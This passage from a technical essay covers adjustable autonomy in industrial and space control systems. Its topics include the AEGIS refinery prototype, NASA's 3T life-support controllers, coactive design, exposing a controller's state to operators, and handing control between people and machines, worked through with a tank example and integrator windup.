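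AEGIS worked on top of a refinery's existing control system, which ran thousands of simple loops, each adjusting a device such as a valve to hold a temperature or flow at its target. The prototype covered the catalytic cracking unit, where hot catalyst breaks the long molecules of crude oil into shorter ones for products such as gasoline. In a typical unit, software could read about a thousand values and set a few hundred.

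The part of AEGIS that chose and carried out responses stored a library of procedures and picked one for each goal when the goal came up. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, had tested similar ideas on a mobile robot. The robot could start acting with only a partial plan, so it did not commit early to details that later events might make wrong. This flexibility is useful in a refinery, where operators almost never know the exact state of the plant.

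One setting assigned responsibility for a procedure or action to either the software or a human user, and another determined whether the software was authorised to go ahead. AEGIS acted only if it had both responsibility and authorisation. Engineers could authorise some procedures in advance, such as those that were well tested and urgent, but left most waiting for a user's approval. The procedures also had several levels of detail. For example, the response to a failed pump might include notifying people, starting a backup pump and adjusting valves. An operator could take over the valves and leave the rest to AEGIS.

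Musliner and Krebsbach call this "combinatorial" adjustable autonomy because, in principle, the software could do any combination of the tasks it was capable of. In practice, the combinations were limited. Some valves had no automatic controller, so AEGIS had to ask workers in the field to turn them. The plant's engineers chose to keep certain functions out of its control. Only AEGIS could update its internal models, so people could not take over that work.

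Timing was a harder problem, because the right action in a refinery depends on when someone takes it. If an operator takes over a step but is slow to carry it out, the later steps AEGIS has planned may become wrong. Musliner and Krebsbach's solution was to have the software keep monitoring progress after a person had taken over. If progress was too slow, it could remind the operator or switch to a different plan. It could also override the operator, but only if authorised in advance.

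The evidence for AEGIS came from a simulator that the industry used to train plant staff. The prototype handled various failures in the cracking unit's air supply, but Musliner and Krebsbach admit that it had less knowledge than a newly trained operator. They were planning limited field tests. In *Projection and Reaction for Decision Support in Refineries* (2005), Krebsbach and Musliner presented AEGIS as a decision support system. They listed whether operators carried out approved procedures consistently among the uncertainties it faced. This is a problem for software that leaves steps to people, because a step done by hand may not have followed the procedure.

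Refining still has many old systems. PTQ (2025), a refining trade magazine, lists ageing infrastructure and legacy systems among refiners' challenges and promotes "industrial autonomy" as the next source of efficiency.

### Starting from full autonomy

In 1999, after years of adapting 3T case by case, Bonasso proposed a general rule for deciding which paths to build. Under this rule, engineers design the machine and its controller for full autonomy, then relax the autonomy layer by layer, starting at the top. A person can first stand in for the planner, then for the sequencer, and finally for the skills.

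The rule has a clear advantage for task paths, because if the machine can do every step, a person who takes one over adds an alternative without removing any. Starting at the top is also simpler, since the layers below the planner can take commands from a person just as they did from the planner. If a person replaces a skill instead, the sequencer is still running above and needs a way to send the person instructions and detect when the work is finished.

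### Starting from how person and machine depend on each other

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues think autonomy is the wrong starting point. Their paper *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) points out that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. It also argues that the usual levels of autonomy can be misleading about who is in control. For example, a machine that lists options for a person to choose from can determine the outcome by leaving some out, if the person has no other way to know them. Yet listing options seems to be a lower level of autonomy than choosing among them.

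Their alternative is to design around interdependence, the ways person and machine rely on each other. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two kinds. A dependence is hard if one party lacks something it needs for the task, as when a robot can't lift a heavy load alone. It is soft if a party could manage alone but would do better with help. The count of 64 allocations leaves out soft dependence because it gives each step a single performer. On the tank, a person can hear a noisy bearing while the program watches the level, and running the pump safely may need both.

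Such help is possible only if the software can accept it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues gave navigation as an example in an earlier paper with the same main title. A person can help a robot choose its route only if the navigation algorithm allows outside guidance.

#### The analysis table

To find out where help would be useful, Johnson and colleagues use a table. Each row contains a subtask and a capacity that it requires, such as sensing something or making a decision. The columns list possible teams, with one party as the performer and the others in support. Each party gets a colour:

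| Colour | The performer | A supporting party |
|---|---|---|
| Green | can do the task | could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | can do it, but not with full reliability | could make it more reliable |
| Orange | can do only part of what it requires | must help for the task to succeed |
| Red | can't do it | can't help |

A robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis illustrates the method. The subtask is avoiding an obstacle, and the required capacity is judging whether the robot can drive through it. The robot can make this judgement but sometimes gets it wrong, so it is marked yellow as the performer. A person could make the judgement more reliable, so the person is marked yellow in support.

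The row leads to three requirements. The robot must send a picture so the person can see the obstacle. It must ask before it drives on. The person's answer must change what the robot does, so the driving software needs a way to take that answer as input. Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed the picture and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

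A complete table repeats the analysis with the person as the performer. For an existing system, the table can show what is missing before anyone changes the software.

#### A script that was too rigid

Johnson and colleagues used this method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. In one of the three tasks, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

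The team first tried to automate part of this by recording a successful grasp and lift of the hose and playing it back as a script. This often failed because the robot could not reliably position its hand or check its own grasp, and the operator had no chance to check it either. The team then played the script one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance. The operator could now spot a problem, but still had to abandon the script and record a new one. Finally, the team let the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

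The team used 50 scripts across the competition's five hose runs, and half of them ran without intervention. In each run, the operator paused scripts about nine times to check on them and corrected about seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered each time by retrying, making adjustments or using another approach.

A rarely used way of controlling the robot's arm proved valuable. For 99% of arm commands, the operator dragged a virtual arm into position on the screen and the software calculated the joint angles. The other 1% controlled individual joints directly. An engineer going by usage alone might have removed the direct controls, but without them the team would have failed three of the five runs.

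The team placed first among the 26 that qualified, scoring 52 out of 60 points to the runner-up's 39. This doesn't prove the design method was responsible, since the teams also differed in skill and software. The history of the script is better evidence because the team and the task stayed the same, although Johnson and colleagues do not give failure rates for the two earlier versions.

### What the two approaches imply for an existing system

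In a closed autonomous system, the machine can already do every step, so the first half of Bonasso's rule is complete. The second half gives a sensible order for giving the operator control. On the tank, the engineer would first let the operator change the target level, then choose between filling and heating, and only then run the pump. But the operator with the noisy bearing needs the pump now. Using Johnson and colleagues' table, the engineer would start with the pump, because a person can notice something there that the program can't detect. With either approach, the engineer also has to create openings in a program written as a single piece, because it has no layers to relax one at a time.

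The difference matters more for a teleoperated system. Under Bonasso's rule, the engineer would have to automate every step before relaxing the autonomy of any, including steps that need sensors the machine does not have. Johnson and colleagues would automate only where it helps. Their team never taught the robot to recognise the hose, because the operator could do this easily. The operator placed a virtual hose over the real one on the screen, and the software used the virtual hose's position to plan where the robot should walk. This saved a lot of work in a project that had only nine months.

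For most teleoperated systems this looks like the better choice, because it can produce a useful intermediate level early and with moderate effort. But the system then can't do some steps automatically. That is a small inconvenience when the communication delay is half a second, but a Mars rover would have to stop at every object and wait for an answer from Earth.

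## Showing a person what the software is doing

The tank's program now accepts a separate pump command and can start heating after someone else has filled the tank. To use either change safely, the operator has to know what the program is doing at that moment. Suppose that two minutes after filling began, the screen shows a level of 31 litres and a pump rate of 10 litres a minute. Both numbers look ordinary, but the tank started at 25 litres and should gain 7 litres a minute, so it should hold 39 by now. It has gained only 3 litres a minute, so either the pump is delivering 6 litres a minute instead of 10, or the tank has a leak.

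An operator who remembers the starting level, the starting time and the outflow can work this out. Someone who has just walked in can't.

### What the operator needs to know

Before stepping in, a person needs to know the program's mode and current step, the goal that the step serves, its expected effect and deadline, the effect so far, and what the program will do next. A program that stores only the level and the pump rate has very little of this:

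| Item | Two minutes into filling | What the program has |
|---|---|---|
| Mode and step | Automatic, filling | Nothing. The engineer has to add a variable and update it at every change of step. |
| Goal | 60 litres, so that heating can start | The number 60 in its code, with no stated link to heating |
| Expected effect | 39 litres now, 60 after five minutes | Nothing. The engineer has to add a calculation. |
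| Deadline | 60 litres within six minutes | Nothing. The engineer has to add a timer and choose the limit. |
| Measured effect | 31 litres, gaining 3 a minute | The level. The rate of gain needs earlier levels, which the program overwrites. |
| Next action | Start the heater at 60 litres, or stop the pump and raise an alarm at the deadline | The order of steps in its code, but no alarm |

The expected level after t minutes is

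L(t) = L₀ + (p − q)·t

where L₀ is the starting level, p is the pump rate and q is the outflow. After two minutes this gives 25 + (10 − 3) × 2 = 39 litres. The program can easily save the starting level from now on. The outflow is harder, because if it varies, the engineer has to install a flow meter.

For equipment with more complicated behaviour, a simulation can supply the expected effect. Dorais and colleagues suggested comparing the real system's responses with simulated ones. If switching on a heater raises the temperature in the simulation but not in the room, the heater or the temperature sensor may be faulty.

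They also wanted supervisors to be able to follow the software without watching it constantly. Important events, anomalies and requests for information should stand out, and details such as recent actions and configuration changes should be easy to find. On the tank, a single line such as "Filling, 8 litres behind" could normally be enough. The operator can open the rest of the table when that line looks wrong.

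### NASA's 1997 life-support test

NASA's 1997 life-support test gave its engineers months of experience supervising a controller that ran mostly without them. Four people lived in a sealed chamber at Johnson Space Center for 91 days while equipment recycled their air and water. *Biological and Physical-Chemical Life Support Systems Integration* (1998) describes the test as the first in the US space programme to combine biological systems with physical and chemical ones to recover air, water and solid waste.

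Wheat in a separate chamber absorbed carbon dioxide and produced enough oxygen for one of the four people. More conventional equipment regenerated oxygen for the other three. During parts of the test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days. The burning used up oxygen and produced carbon dioxide for the wheat.

The gas-transfer controller had to move both gases between the crew, the wheat, the incinerator and several storage tanks. It used all three layers of 3T:

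- The skills connected the software to the gas-transfer hardware and saved data for analysis.
- The sequencer kept oxygen and carbon dioxide in the plant chamber at the right concentrations, kept up the oxygen supply during incineration, and responded to faults.
- The planner managed the stored oxygen, which both the crew and the incinerator needed. It also scheduled the airlock, which the engineers used for burning waste as well as for germinating, planting and harvesting crops.

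Dorais and colleagues report that the controller ran around the clock for 73 days. In earlier tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day, or 112 hours a week, at the life-support workstation. *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* (Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues, 1998) describes the software in those tests as traditional process control that needed a lot of manual work. With the new controller, gas transfer took 6 to 8 hours a week, each incineration took 6 hours, and each harvest took 3 hours. With an incineration every 4 days and a harvest every 16 to 20 days, the total was about 18 to 20 hours a week, more than half of it for incineration. In weeks with no incineration, the average was about 7 to 9 hours.

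This is a large reduction, but the comparison is between different tests with different equipment. *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery, 2003) also reports that other life-support equipment in these tests was not automated, so people stayed on duty 24 hours a day. The new controller saved a lot of work at one workstation, but this did not show that the whole test could run unattended.

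#### Standing in for a layer

A person could stand in for any layer of the gas-transfer controller by choosing the overall strategy, ordering the individual actions or activating a hardware controller by hand. This also made the system easier to install, because the developers could start with the skills and have a person do the work of the upper layers until those were added.

Users could specify preferred instruments, and could change target values and alarm limits without stopping the software. When someone removed a sensor for calibration, the controller adapted automatically. An interlock, a safety rule that blocks an action under stated conditions, could suspend all control.

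People needed these features when they wanted to try a different tactic, when an instrument was unavailable, or when there was a biological problem. For example, when wheat died because nutrients had leached out, the engineers had to plant extra crops and adjust the nutrients by hand.

### Getting the software to export its state

People needed more than the controller's layers and manual commands to supervise it. Schreckenghost concludes in *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) that engineers have to modify the control software itself in three ways.

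The control software has to export its actions together with their intended effects. "Pump set to 10 to reach 60 litres by 2.05" is much more useful to an operator than "pump set to 10", because the operator can tell at 2.05 whether the action worked.

The user interface has to support requests for information in both directions. A person may ask why a pump has stopped, and the software may need information that only a person can provide. For example, NASA's control software requested laboratory results from engineers when no sensor in the equipment could make the measurement.

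Finally, people need a way to start control tasks themselves, as when the tank's operator fills the tank with a hose and then starts the heating.

The water recovery system that the same group automated next shows why the software also needs information about what people are doing. Halfway through its test, engineers began clearing some of its tubes by hand, which often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown. The software correctly detected the low pressure but had no way to register that a person was causing it. Bonasso and colleagues added a control to the display that set a marker in the software's memory for twenty minutes. While the marker was there, the software still gave the warning but did not shut anything down.

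#### The interaction layer

Schreckenghost's group began adding a fourth layer to 3T, called the interaction layer. It collects information from the planner, the sequencer and the skills, and combines it into one view of what the controller is doing and what each action should achieve. It also lets a person intervene at each of those layers. By 1999 the group had built reusable interface software for the sequencer and the skills.

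Schreckenghost lists thirteen things a user could do with the layer at that stage. Seven let the user monitor the controller as it runs, such as following the sequence of tasks, seeing which of several methods the sequencer chose, and comparing actions with their consequences. Four are for reviewing logs and plots of past operation. Only two let the user intervene, by changing what is in the sequencer's memory or by executing one of its tasks manually.

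That imbalance makes sense because a person who has been away for six hours has a lot to catch up on before acting. The two ways of intervening are also quite powerful. If a technician closes the tank's inlet valve by hand and no sensor detects it, the operator can correct the valve's state in memory, and every later step that checks this state will use the right value.

The interface layer needs its own model of the task, because the software's representation of a situation differs from the way people describe it. In an example from Schreckenghost and colleagues, the device labelled v0102 in the software is the one engineers call the blower valve. Their interface also had to recognise combinations of device states and label them as operating modes, which were meaningful to the engineers but not used by the automatic control. The group recommended keeping such translations in the interface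 and out of the control software.

Any step or goal that affects control should come from the controller, and the interface can then translate it into words the operators use. If the interface instead works out the mode from device states, its label can become wrong without any error message when an engineer later changes how the controller behaves.

The group later extended the idea to several people supervising several controllers. *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents* (Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues) describes a design in which each crew member has a software assistant. The assistant has rules about which events matter to that person's current role and how to report them. For example, a person away from a computer might get an audible message, while someone at a desk gets a graphical one. Crew members could also set up temporary monitors for an unusual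 situation. The design addresses the problem that nobody may be looking at the displays, which better displays can't solve.

### What visible state costs

The effort required is easier to see in the water recovery system, because Bonasso and colleagues describe two years of building and running its controller. They had a better starting point than most retrofit projects, since they helped choose the hardware and could build the whole controller themselves. In their earlier life-support projects, they had to connect 3T to existing software and hardware. The new controller handled about 200 sensors and actuators.

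#### Finding the state

Even so, some of the state was hard to get. The project chose pumps that gave no feedback on their speed, because the alternatives either cost too much or could not work at the required pressures. The controller therefore had to infer from the pressure in the tubes whether a pump had responded. This took three to five minutes, because there was only one pressure sensor for eight tubes. The engineers decided that the water system could tolerate the delay. The tank needs only five minutes to fill, so the same delay there could hide a failed pump until filling should have finished.

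The tank's stored pump rate has the same weakness, because it is the rate the program commanded, which may differ from the rate the pump delivers. A display that labels it "flow" would show the wrong value when the pump fails. The engineer has to find out where every displayed value comes from and mark which ones are measurements.

Some of the information may not be in the system at all, like the conditions that NASA's written procedures left out.

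#### Changing code that never recorded it

At first, the water system's displays received data only from the skills, so they could show tank levels, pump speeds and valve positions, but not the sequencer's goal. The main problem they could detect was a lost connection to the skills. The engineers later added a signal showing whether the skills and the sequencer were still communicating.

Bonasso and colleagues thought that information from the upper layers would have been more valuable, but they had limited resources for software development. They tried providing it twice. In one case, the sequencer sent a message to the displays, the log and people's email when it was about to clear growth from the tubes. In the other, they put the sequencer's log of its procedures on the web for two weeks. No serious faults occurred then, so the experiment did not test whether the log would help in one.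 But engineers in the laboratory already used the same log regularly to find the causes of problems.

The engineer's work grows with the number of steps in the program. If a program has 20 steps and each needs a goal, an expected effect, a deadline and a next action, the engineer has to write 80 definitions. A program written as a single piece may also mix several steps in one calculation, so the engineer has to decide where each step begins before writing its definitions.

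Recording a system's state helps it resume after a shutdown, as well as informing people. The water system's sequencer saved its internal state every 30 seconds. The system had to stop about 25 times for hardware failures and lost power five or six times. When the staff restarted it, the sequencer could read the last saved state, check the valves and pumps, and continue from, for example, twenty minutes into a phase. An engineer who has to justify recording state may find this benefit easier to argue for than a better display.

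#### Agreeing on formats

Each program that receives the data has to interpret it the same way. In the 1997 test, engineers copied logs to the central archive by hand three times a week because the computers had different custom interfaces. They also had to reconfigure the data connections for each incineration.

The water team wanted logs they could open in the displays, a web browser and Excel. Throughout the test, its members asked for new data, which changed the format of the logs and the variables on the displays. The display software then had to be updated on every engineer's computer, so the developers put new versions on a web page, and the software prompted engineers to download them when it started.

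#### Timing and bandwidth

Sending more data more often gives a better picture but leaves more to store and read. The skills in the water system broadcast their data every 15 seconds, but the logs recorded it only every five minutes to keep the amount manageable. The system was slow, so this was enough for nearly everything.

The exception was cleaning a membrane, which took at most four minutes. An engineer needed to know how often this happened to find the best cleaning schedule, but many cleanings did not appear in the log. If a cleaning starts at a random moment and lasts d minutes, a log with an entry every five minutes has a d/5 chance of recording it. On average, such a log misses one in five four-minute cleanings and three in five two-minute cleanings.

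The developers solved this by writing a detector that checked every 15-second broadcast for signs of cleaning and set a yes-or-no marker in the next five-minute record, so they didn't have to store all the data. The same method would work on the tank. If the inlet valve sticks for twenty seconds, the log can record "valve stuck" once instead of storing the valve's position every second.

Exported data can also put the controller at risk if it shares a channel with commands. About every six weeks, a faulty data packet stopped the water system's sequencer. Unread messages then piled up in the server that connected all the programs until it crashed about an hour later. The crash took down the displays, the logs and the skills, which left the pumps and valves at their last settings. In one case, a pump emptied a tank and then pushed air into the filter beds. In another, air entered the high-pressure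 membranes and ruined them.

The programs shared a server, so a fault in one could stop the rest, although the displays didn't cause these failures. The developers fixed the immediate danger by having the skills put their equipment in a safe state after five minutes without contact from the sequencer. An engineer adding displays to an old controller can reduce the risk further by sending the displays a one-way copy of the data and discarding old messages when the queue is full.

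#### Displays and maintenance

Once the software can export its state, someone still has to design screens to show it. The water system's displays showed a diagram of the equipment, and users could click on a part for more detail. During the first months, the engineers kept asking for information the original design had left out, such as how long the current phase had been running. The developers could add it without disturbing the control code, because the programming language let them change a running program.

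Developers also have to update the displays when the controller changes. One procedure for a condensate pump originally needed two methods. When the developers connected the pump's subsystem to the rest of the plant, they had to add five more methods and rewrite the original two. A display that shows which method is active would have had to change each time.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much work it takes to add visible state to an existing controller. According to Bonasso and colleagues, initial development of the water controller took about four and a half months, with roughly a month for each of four subsystems and two weeks for testing them together. They don't give a separate figure for exporting state or building displays. The accounts of the 1997 controller include the operators' hours but not the developers'. An engineer planning a retrofit should therefore try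 it on one subsystem before estimating the rest.

### Guessing the state from outside

It would take less work to leave the old program alone and infer its state from the data it already provides. The Shuttle robot-arm assistant inferred the crew's steps from telemetry, and the detector for membrane cleaning worked in a similar way. During cleaning, a pump ran in reverse at a third of its normal speed, which made cleaning easy to recognise without querying the sequencer.

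The method fails when two internal states produce the same readings. Suppose the tank holds 52 litres, the pump is off and the level is falling by 3 litres a minute. The program could be in either of two states:

- It is filling the tank and waiting for the inlet valve to open. As soon as the valve opens, the pump will start at 10 litres a minute.
- It is running a cleaning routine that lets the level fall to 45 litres before refilling. The pump will stay off until then, whatever happens to the valve.

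In both states, the level is 52 litres now and will be 49 litres in one minute, provided the valve stays shut. No calculation based only on the level and pump rate can distinguish the two states over that minute, because those numbers are the same in both. The difference matters to a technician who is about to work on the pump. If the program is waiting for the valve and someone frees it, the pump will start while the technician is working on it.

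A monitor that infers the program's current task from past records can still mislead the operator. If the program was filling in 19 out of 20 similar cases, a monitor that always displays "filling" will be right 95% of the time. The operator may come to rely on it and then open the valve during cleaning, expecting the pump to start.

Waiting can help the operator tell the two states apart. In the cleaning routine, the level takes two minutes and 20 seconds to fall from 52 litres to 45, and then the program starts to refill the tank. But the operator may need to act sooner, and if the valve happens to open at that moment, the test is inconclusive. Another signal is better. If the program sends an "open" command to the valve only when filling, the engineer can tap the wire that carries the command to distinguish the two states.

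Inferring the program's state from sensor readings is reasonable when each state that matters produces distinct readings. The engineer can check this before building anything by listing the program's states and looking for pairs that give the same readings but lead to different actions. Distinguishing the states in such a pair requires another sensor or a change to the program. Until then, the display should show both possibilities, such as "filling or cleaning", instead of only the likelier one.

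### Controllers with no written steps

In an ordinary program, an engineer can usually find the line of code where filling ends and add an instruction to record it. A controller learned end to end may have no such line, because a neural network, essentially a large set of numbers adjusted during training, turns sensor readings directly into commands.

A network could learn to run the tank from a year of recordings of a skilled operator. Every second, it would take the last ten minutes of levels and temperatures and output a pump rate, a valve position and a heater setting. At 31 litres it would set the pump to 10, because the operator usually did so at that level. It would not need to represent "filling" or a target of 60 litres, or to predict when the tank will be full.

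An engineer with access to the neural network can export every number inside it, but the numbers have no labels. With a closed program, the engineer has to make existing steps visible, but with a neural network they first have to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to a step.

One way to show the current step is to train a second, smaller program to predict it from the numbers inside the network. This requires recordings in which people have labelled the steps. A good score can be misleading. On the tank, the level alone nearly always reveals the step, so the smaller program may have learned only to recognise the level. The two states at 52 litres make a better test, because the current readings are the same in both. If the predictions can separate waiting for the valve from cleaning, the network must have kept information from earlier readings. Even then, the network may not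 be using that information to choose its commands.

The engineer can calculate the expected effect of a command without looking inside the network. The formula for the water level depends on the pump and the outflow, so it works for any controller. It predicts how the current command should affect the tank, but it can't predict what the controller will do next. A robot arm in a cluttered room has no formula this simple, and a learned prediction of its movements would add its own errors.

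A more thorough solution is to split the controller in two. One part chooses a step and states it in words, such as "fill the tank", and the other turns those words and the sensor readings into commands. This restores something like the division between sequencer and skills. A person can read the current step and interrupt it by replacing the words.

Describing the software's current step in words helps the operator only if those words control the commands. To check this, the engineer can keep the readings the same and change "fill the tank" to "hold the level". The pump should drop from 10 litres a minute to 3. If it stays at 10, the words don't control the pump, and the operator can't rely on them to understand the step or change it.

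The displayed words can also be out of date. If the controller updates them every five seconds, the tank gains at most about 0.6 litres between updates. A robot arm moving at half a metre per second could travel 2.5 metres in that time, so it would need faster updates or a separate stop.

Splitting a finished network this way usually means retraining it on recordings that show where each step begins and ends. An engineer who has only the finished network can still put a selector between it and the pump, compare the level with the forecast, and let the operator take over when the two diverge. The operator would know something had gone wrong, but not which step to resume.

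## Handing control over and taking it back

Taking control from the tank's program is usually easier than giving it back. An operator who takes over can look at the tank, read the display and ask whoever was on shift before. When the program resumes, it has only its sensors and the data it stored before the operator took over, some of which may be out of date.

Suppose the operator opens a drain valve to flush out sediment while running the pump by hand, and leaves it half open. The tank now loses 5 litres a minute instead of 3, and no sensor reports the valve's position. The program resumes with a full tank and runs the pump at 3 litres a minute to match the outflow it has on record. The level falls by 2 litres a minute, and after ten minutes the heating element is exposed.

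When a person hands control back to a robot, the actual state may differ from what the program expects, which Kortenkamp and colleagues saw as a significant problem for traded control. The person may forget to secure a fastener that the robot's next step relies on. More often, the person leaves a tool at a slightly different angle from the one the robot expects. The program's record of the task can also be wrong, for example if the person has already finished a step that is still listed as pending. Entry conditions for each step catch some of these errors, but only in the quantities they check.

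### Checking what the person may have changed

Checking everything after each handover would be thorough but slow. In their simulated space station, Kortenkamp and colleagues had the robot check only what the person's actions were likely to have affected. For example, if someone had used an arm to grasp an object, the software checked the state of all the arms.

In one example, the robot has to pick up a light with its left arm and stow it. The user takes over the grasp but commands the right arm by mistake, and it picks up a fire extinguisher. The software keeps waiting for the left arm. The user notices, grasps the light with the left arm and lets the robot do the rest. The right arm is still holding the extinguisher, but the software has recorded this because the manual method for grasping includes a camera check of the other arms.

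That check existed only because a developer had thought of this mistake. Anyone who retrofits a system likewise has to list, for each step a person can take over, what else that person might disturb. On the tank, an engineer who thinks only of the pump will add a level check but miss the drain valve.

### The TaskBoard robot

A later project replaced general checks with checks at the moment of use. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, described a robot arm that shared a repair job with a person. They built the arm for the project, gave it a pair of cameras on a movable head, and controlled it with 3T. The job was to maintain a mock experiment bay called the TaskBoard, and it went as follows:

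1. A person removes a shielding blanket, which the robot is not dexterous enough to handle.
2. The robot twists two bolts, grips a handle and lifts off a hard cover.
3. It replaces a battery, using its cameras to find the handle because the position is not known in advance.
4. It tightens two maintenance bolts, whose orientation is also unknown.
5. It picks up each crystal that is ready, which it can tell by the colour (green for ready, red for not ready), and holds it in front of the cameras. A human expert decides whether the crystal goes back or the robot replaces it with a new one.
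6. The robot puts the cover back and twists its bolts, and a person replaces the blanket.

Each basic step had its own autonomy setting, as in the Shuttle arm's assistant. By default, the software prompted the user every time to choose whether the robot or the person should do the step. The user could also respond by taking over everything or leaving the rest of the job to the robot.

For a larger task, such as replacing the battery, the user or the planner could make either a person or the robot responsible. This set the basic steps to teleoperation for a person or autonomous for the robot, although the user could still change the setting during the task. When only one of them could physically do a step, as with the blanket, the software did not prompt for a choice.

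A user could take control in the middle of a task by choosing "manual". The sequencer then safely stopped what it was doing and activated the teleoperation skills, which still kept the arm within its joint limits. The user might take over to nudge an arm that had gone to the wrong place without the software detecting it, to move the arm to an object the cameras could not find, or to practise. When the user chose "autonomous" again, the sequencer checked the state of the world before continuing.

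#### From regular scans to locating on demand

In the first phase of the project, the cameras scanned the whole work area at regular intervals to detect changes a person had made, which took a lot of time. For example, if a scan took 30 seconds and the robot made one every five minutes, it would spend a tenth of its time scanning, and a recorded position could still be more than four minutes old when the robot used it.

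In the second phase, the developers wrote a procedure to locate a single item. The sequencer ran it when an operation needed an item whose recorded position was old, or when a step failed, since the item might have moved. The procedure sometimes also checked whether the item was working.

The second trigger depends on detecting the failure. When the robot grasped the battery, its gripper closed until the contact switches touched, and the software compared the gripper's width with the handle's. If they differed, the step counted as failed and the robot tried again. But if a person had swapped the battery for a dead one with the same handle, the grasp would have succeeded and the robot would have carried on with the wrong battery.

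Kortenkamp and colleagues demonstrated the system but published no times or error rates, so it is unclear how much time the new method saved. The principle is easy to apply to the tank, though. The tank's program can treat its recorded outflow as out of date after every handover and measure it again. If the pump delivers 3 litres a minute and the tank loses 2 litres in the first minute, the outflow must be 5 litres a minute, and the program can correct its pump rate without knowing about the drain valve.

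### The pump that jumps

A handover can also go wrong when nobody has changed anything except the pump rate, because the controller's own memory has become misleading. Suppose the program sets the pump with a common type of controller:

u = K_p·e + I, with dI/dt = K_i·e

Here u is the pump rate the controller requests and e is the target minus the level. K_p·e responds to the present shortfall. The integral, I, adds up the shortfall over time, which lets the controller reach the 3 litres a minute that balance the outflow. Let K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.1, with time in minutes, and let I = 3 at first.

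A person takes over when the level is 55 litres, 5 below the target, and holds the pump at 3 litres a minute for ten minutes to spare the bearing. Inflow equals outflow, so the level stays at 55. The controller keeps calculating, and I rises by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 every minute, from 3 to 8. When the person hands back control, the controller's output is 5 + 8 = 13 litres a minute, so the pump jumps from 3 to its limit of 10 and strains the bearing the person was trying to protect.

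Engineers call this integrator windup. The controller kept increasing I because the level was below the target, although its requests had no effect on the pump. After the handover, the level rises past the target to about 64 litres, because I falls only while the level is too high.

A standard remedy is to add a correction that pulls I towards a value consistent with what the pump is really doing:

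dI/dt = K_i·e + (u_applied − u)/T

Here u_applied is the rate the pump receives, and T sets how quickly the correction works. With T = 1 minute, I stops changing when 0.5 + (3 − u) = 0, so u = 3.5. Since u = 5 + I, the integral settles near −1.5. At the handover the pump's rate jumps by only 0.5, from 3 to 3.5. In general the remaining jump is K_i·e·T, so a shorter T makes it smaller.

The correction takes time. If the person hands back control after only 30 seconds, I has fallen from 3 to about 1.2, and the pump still jumps by about 3.2 litres a minute.

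A smooth handover is also not always the best one. The engineer could instead hold I at 3 while the person has control:

| During manual control | Rate requested at handover | Jump in pump rate | Highest level afterwards | Time until the level stays within 1 litre of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I keeps growing | 13 | 7 | 64.3 litres | 18 minutes |
| I stays at 3 | 8 | 5 | 60.3 litres | 1.5 minutes |
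| The correction adjusts I | 3.5 | 0.5 | 60 litres | 14 minutes |

Holding I brings the level back much sooner but makes the pump jump by 5. The correction is better if the pump has a noisy bearing, and holding I is better if the pump is healthy and the level matters more.

The correction requires the controller to receive u_applied, which is easy to overlook in a retrofit. When a selector between the program and the pump passes on the operator's rate, the program has no record of that rate. If the program is closed, sending it the rate doesn't help, because the engineer can't change how it calculates I. Restarting the program at each handover may reset I to 3, which would give the result in the middle row, but the program also loses its current step.

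### Giving person and machine the same input

The selector causes this trouble because it switches between two outputs. *Toward Seamless Transitions Between Shared Control and Supervised Autonomy in Robotic Assistance* (Bustamante, Quere and colleagues, 2021) switches the input instead. The group, at the German Aerospace Center, works on EDAN, a wheelchair with a robot arm for people with motor impairments. The user steers the arm with a joystick or with electrical signals from the muscles, and both methods produce only three numbers as input.

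The software already divided each task into phases. When a user pours from a bottle, the three numbers first control the bottle's movement through the air. Close to the mug, two of them control its tilt and the third controls its height. The software changes phase when a measured distance, angle or force passes a threshold, and it limits the tilt to prevent spills on the table.

The group then added an automatic controller that sends the same three numbers. At each moment it generates a set of possible commands, calculates where each would move the hand, and sends the one that brings the arm closest to the next phase. When the user presses a button, the controller takes over from the current phase. The same software tracked the phases while the user was steering, so there is no second record of the task to update.

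The automatic controller succeeded in 44 of 45 trials of pouring on EDAN, 14 of 15 of grasping and releasing a bottle, and all 15 of opening a drawer. A pouring skill written for EDAN also worked in 14 of 15 trials on a humanoid robot, with small changes to its parameters. In a speed test against one of the paper's authors, the controller moved the bottle to the mug in 5.7 seconds, compared with 7.1 for the author, but their speeds did not differ significantly in the other two phases.

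In these trials, control switched from the person to the robot at the start of each run, from positions that the researchers had chosen within limits. The controller often failed from a poor position because the arm could not reach further or would have hit the robot itself. It also did not account for obstacles outside the task. The method tracks how far the person has got, but this does not guarantee that the robot can continue from there. Bustamante and colleagues had not yet tested it with its intended users.

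This pattern is still attractive for retrofitting a teleoperated machine, because the new software can use the joystick's existing connection. But EDAN's software could already recognise the phases of a task from measurements. On a machine that only passes joystick movements to its motors, the engineer would have to build that ability first.

### Robots that ask for help

A person who supervises several robots can't watch them all, so the robots have to start some handovers themselves. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (Sellner, Heger and colleagues, 2006) describes a team of three robots at Carnegie Mellon University that built a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot carried the cameras. The second, a crane, held each connector to stop it rolling on the floor, and the third pushed the beams into the connectors.

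The software split nearly every task into an action part and a monitoring part, and either the operator or the robots could do each part. When the camera robot lost sight of a marker, a person was better at deciding where to look, but the software was better at detecting that the marker was back in view. The robots were good at sliding a beam into a connector, but the final clearance was about as small as their measurement error, so they sometimes could not tell whether the movement was complete, though a person watching the video often could.

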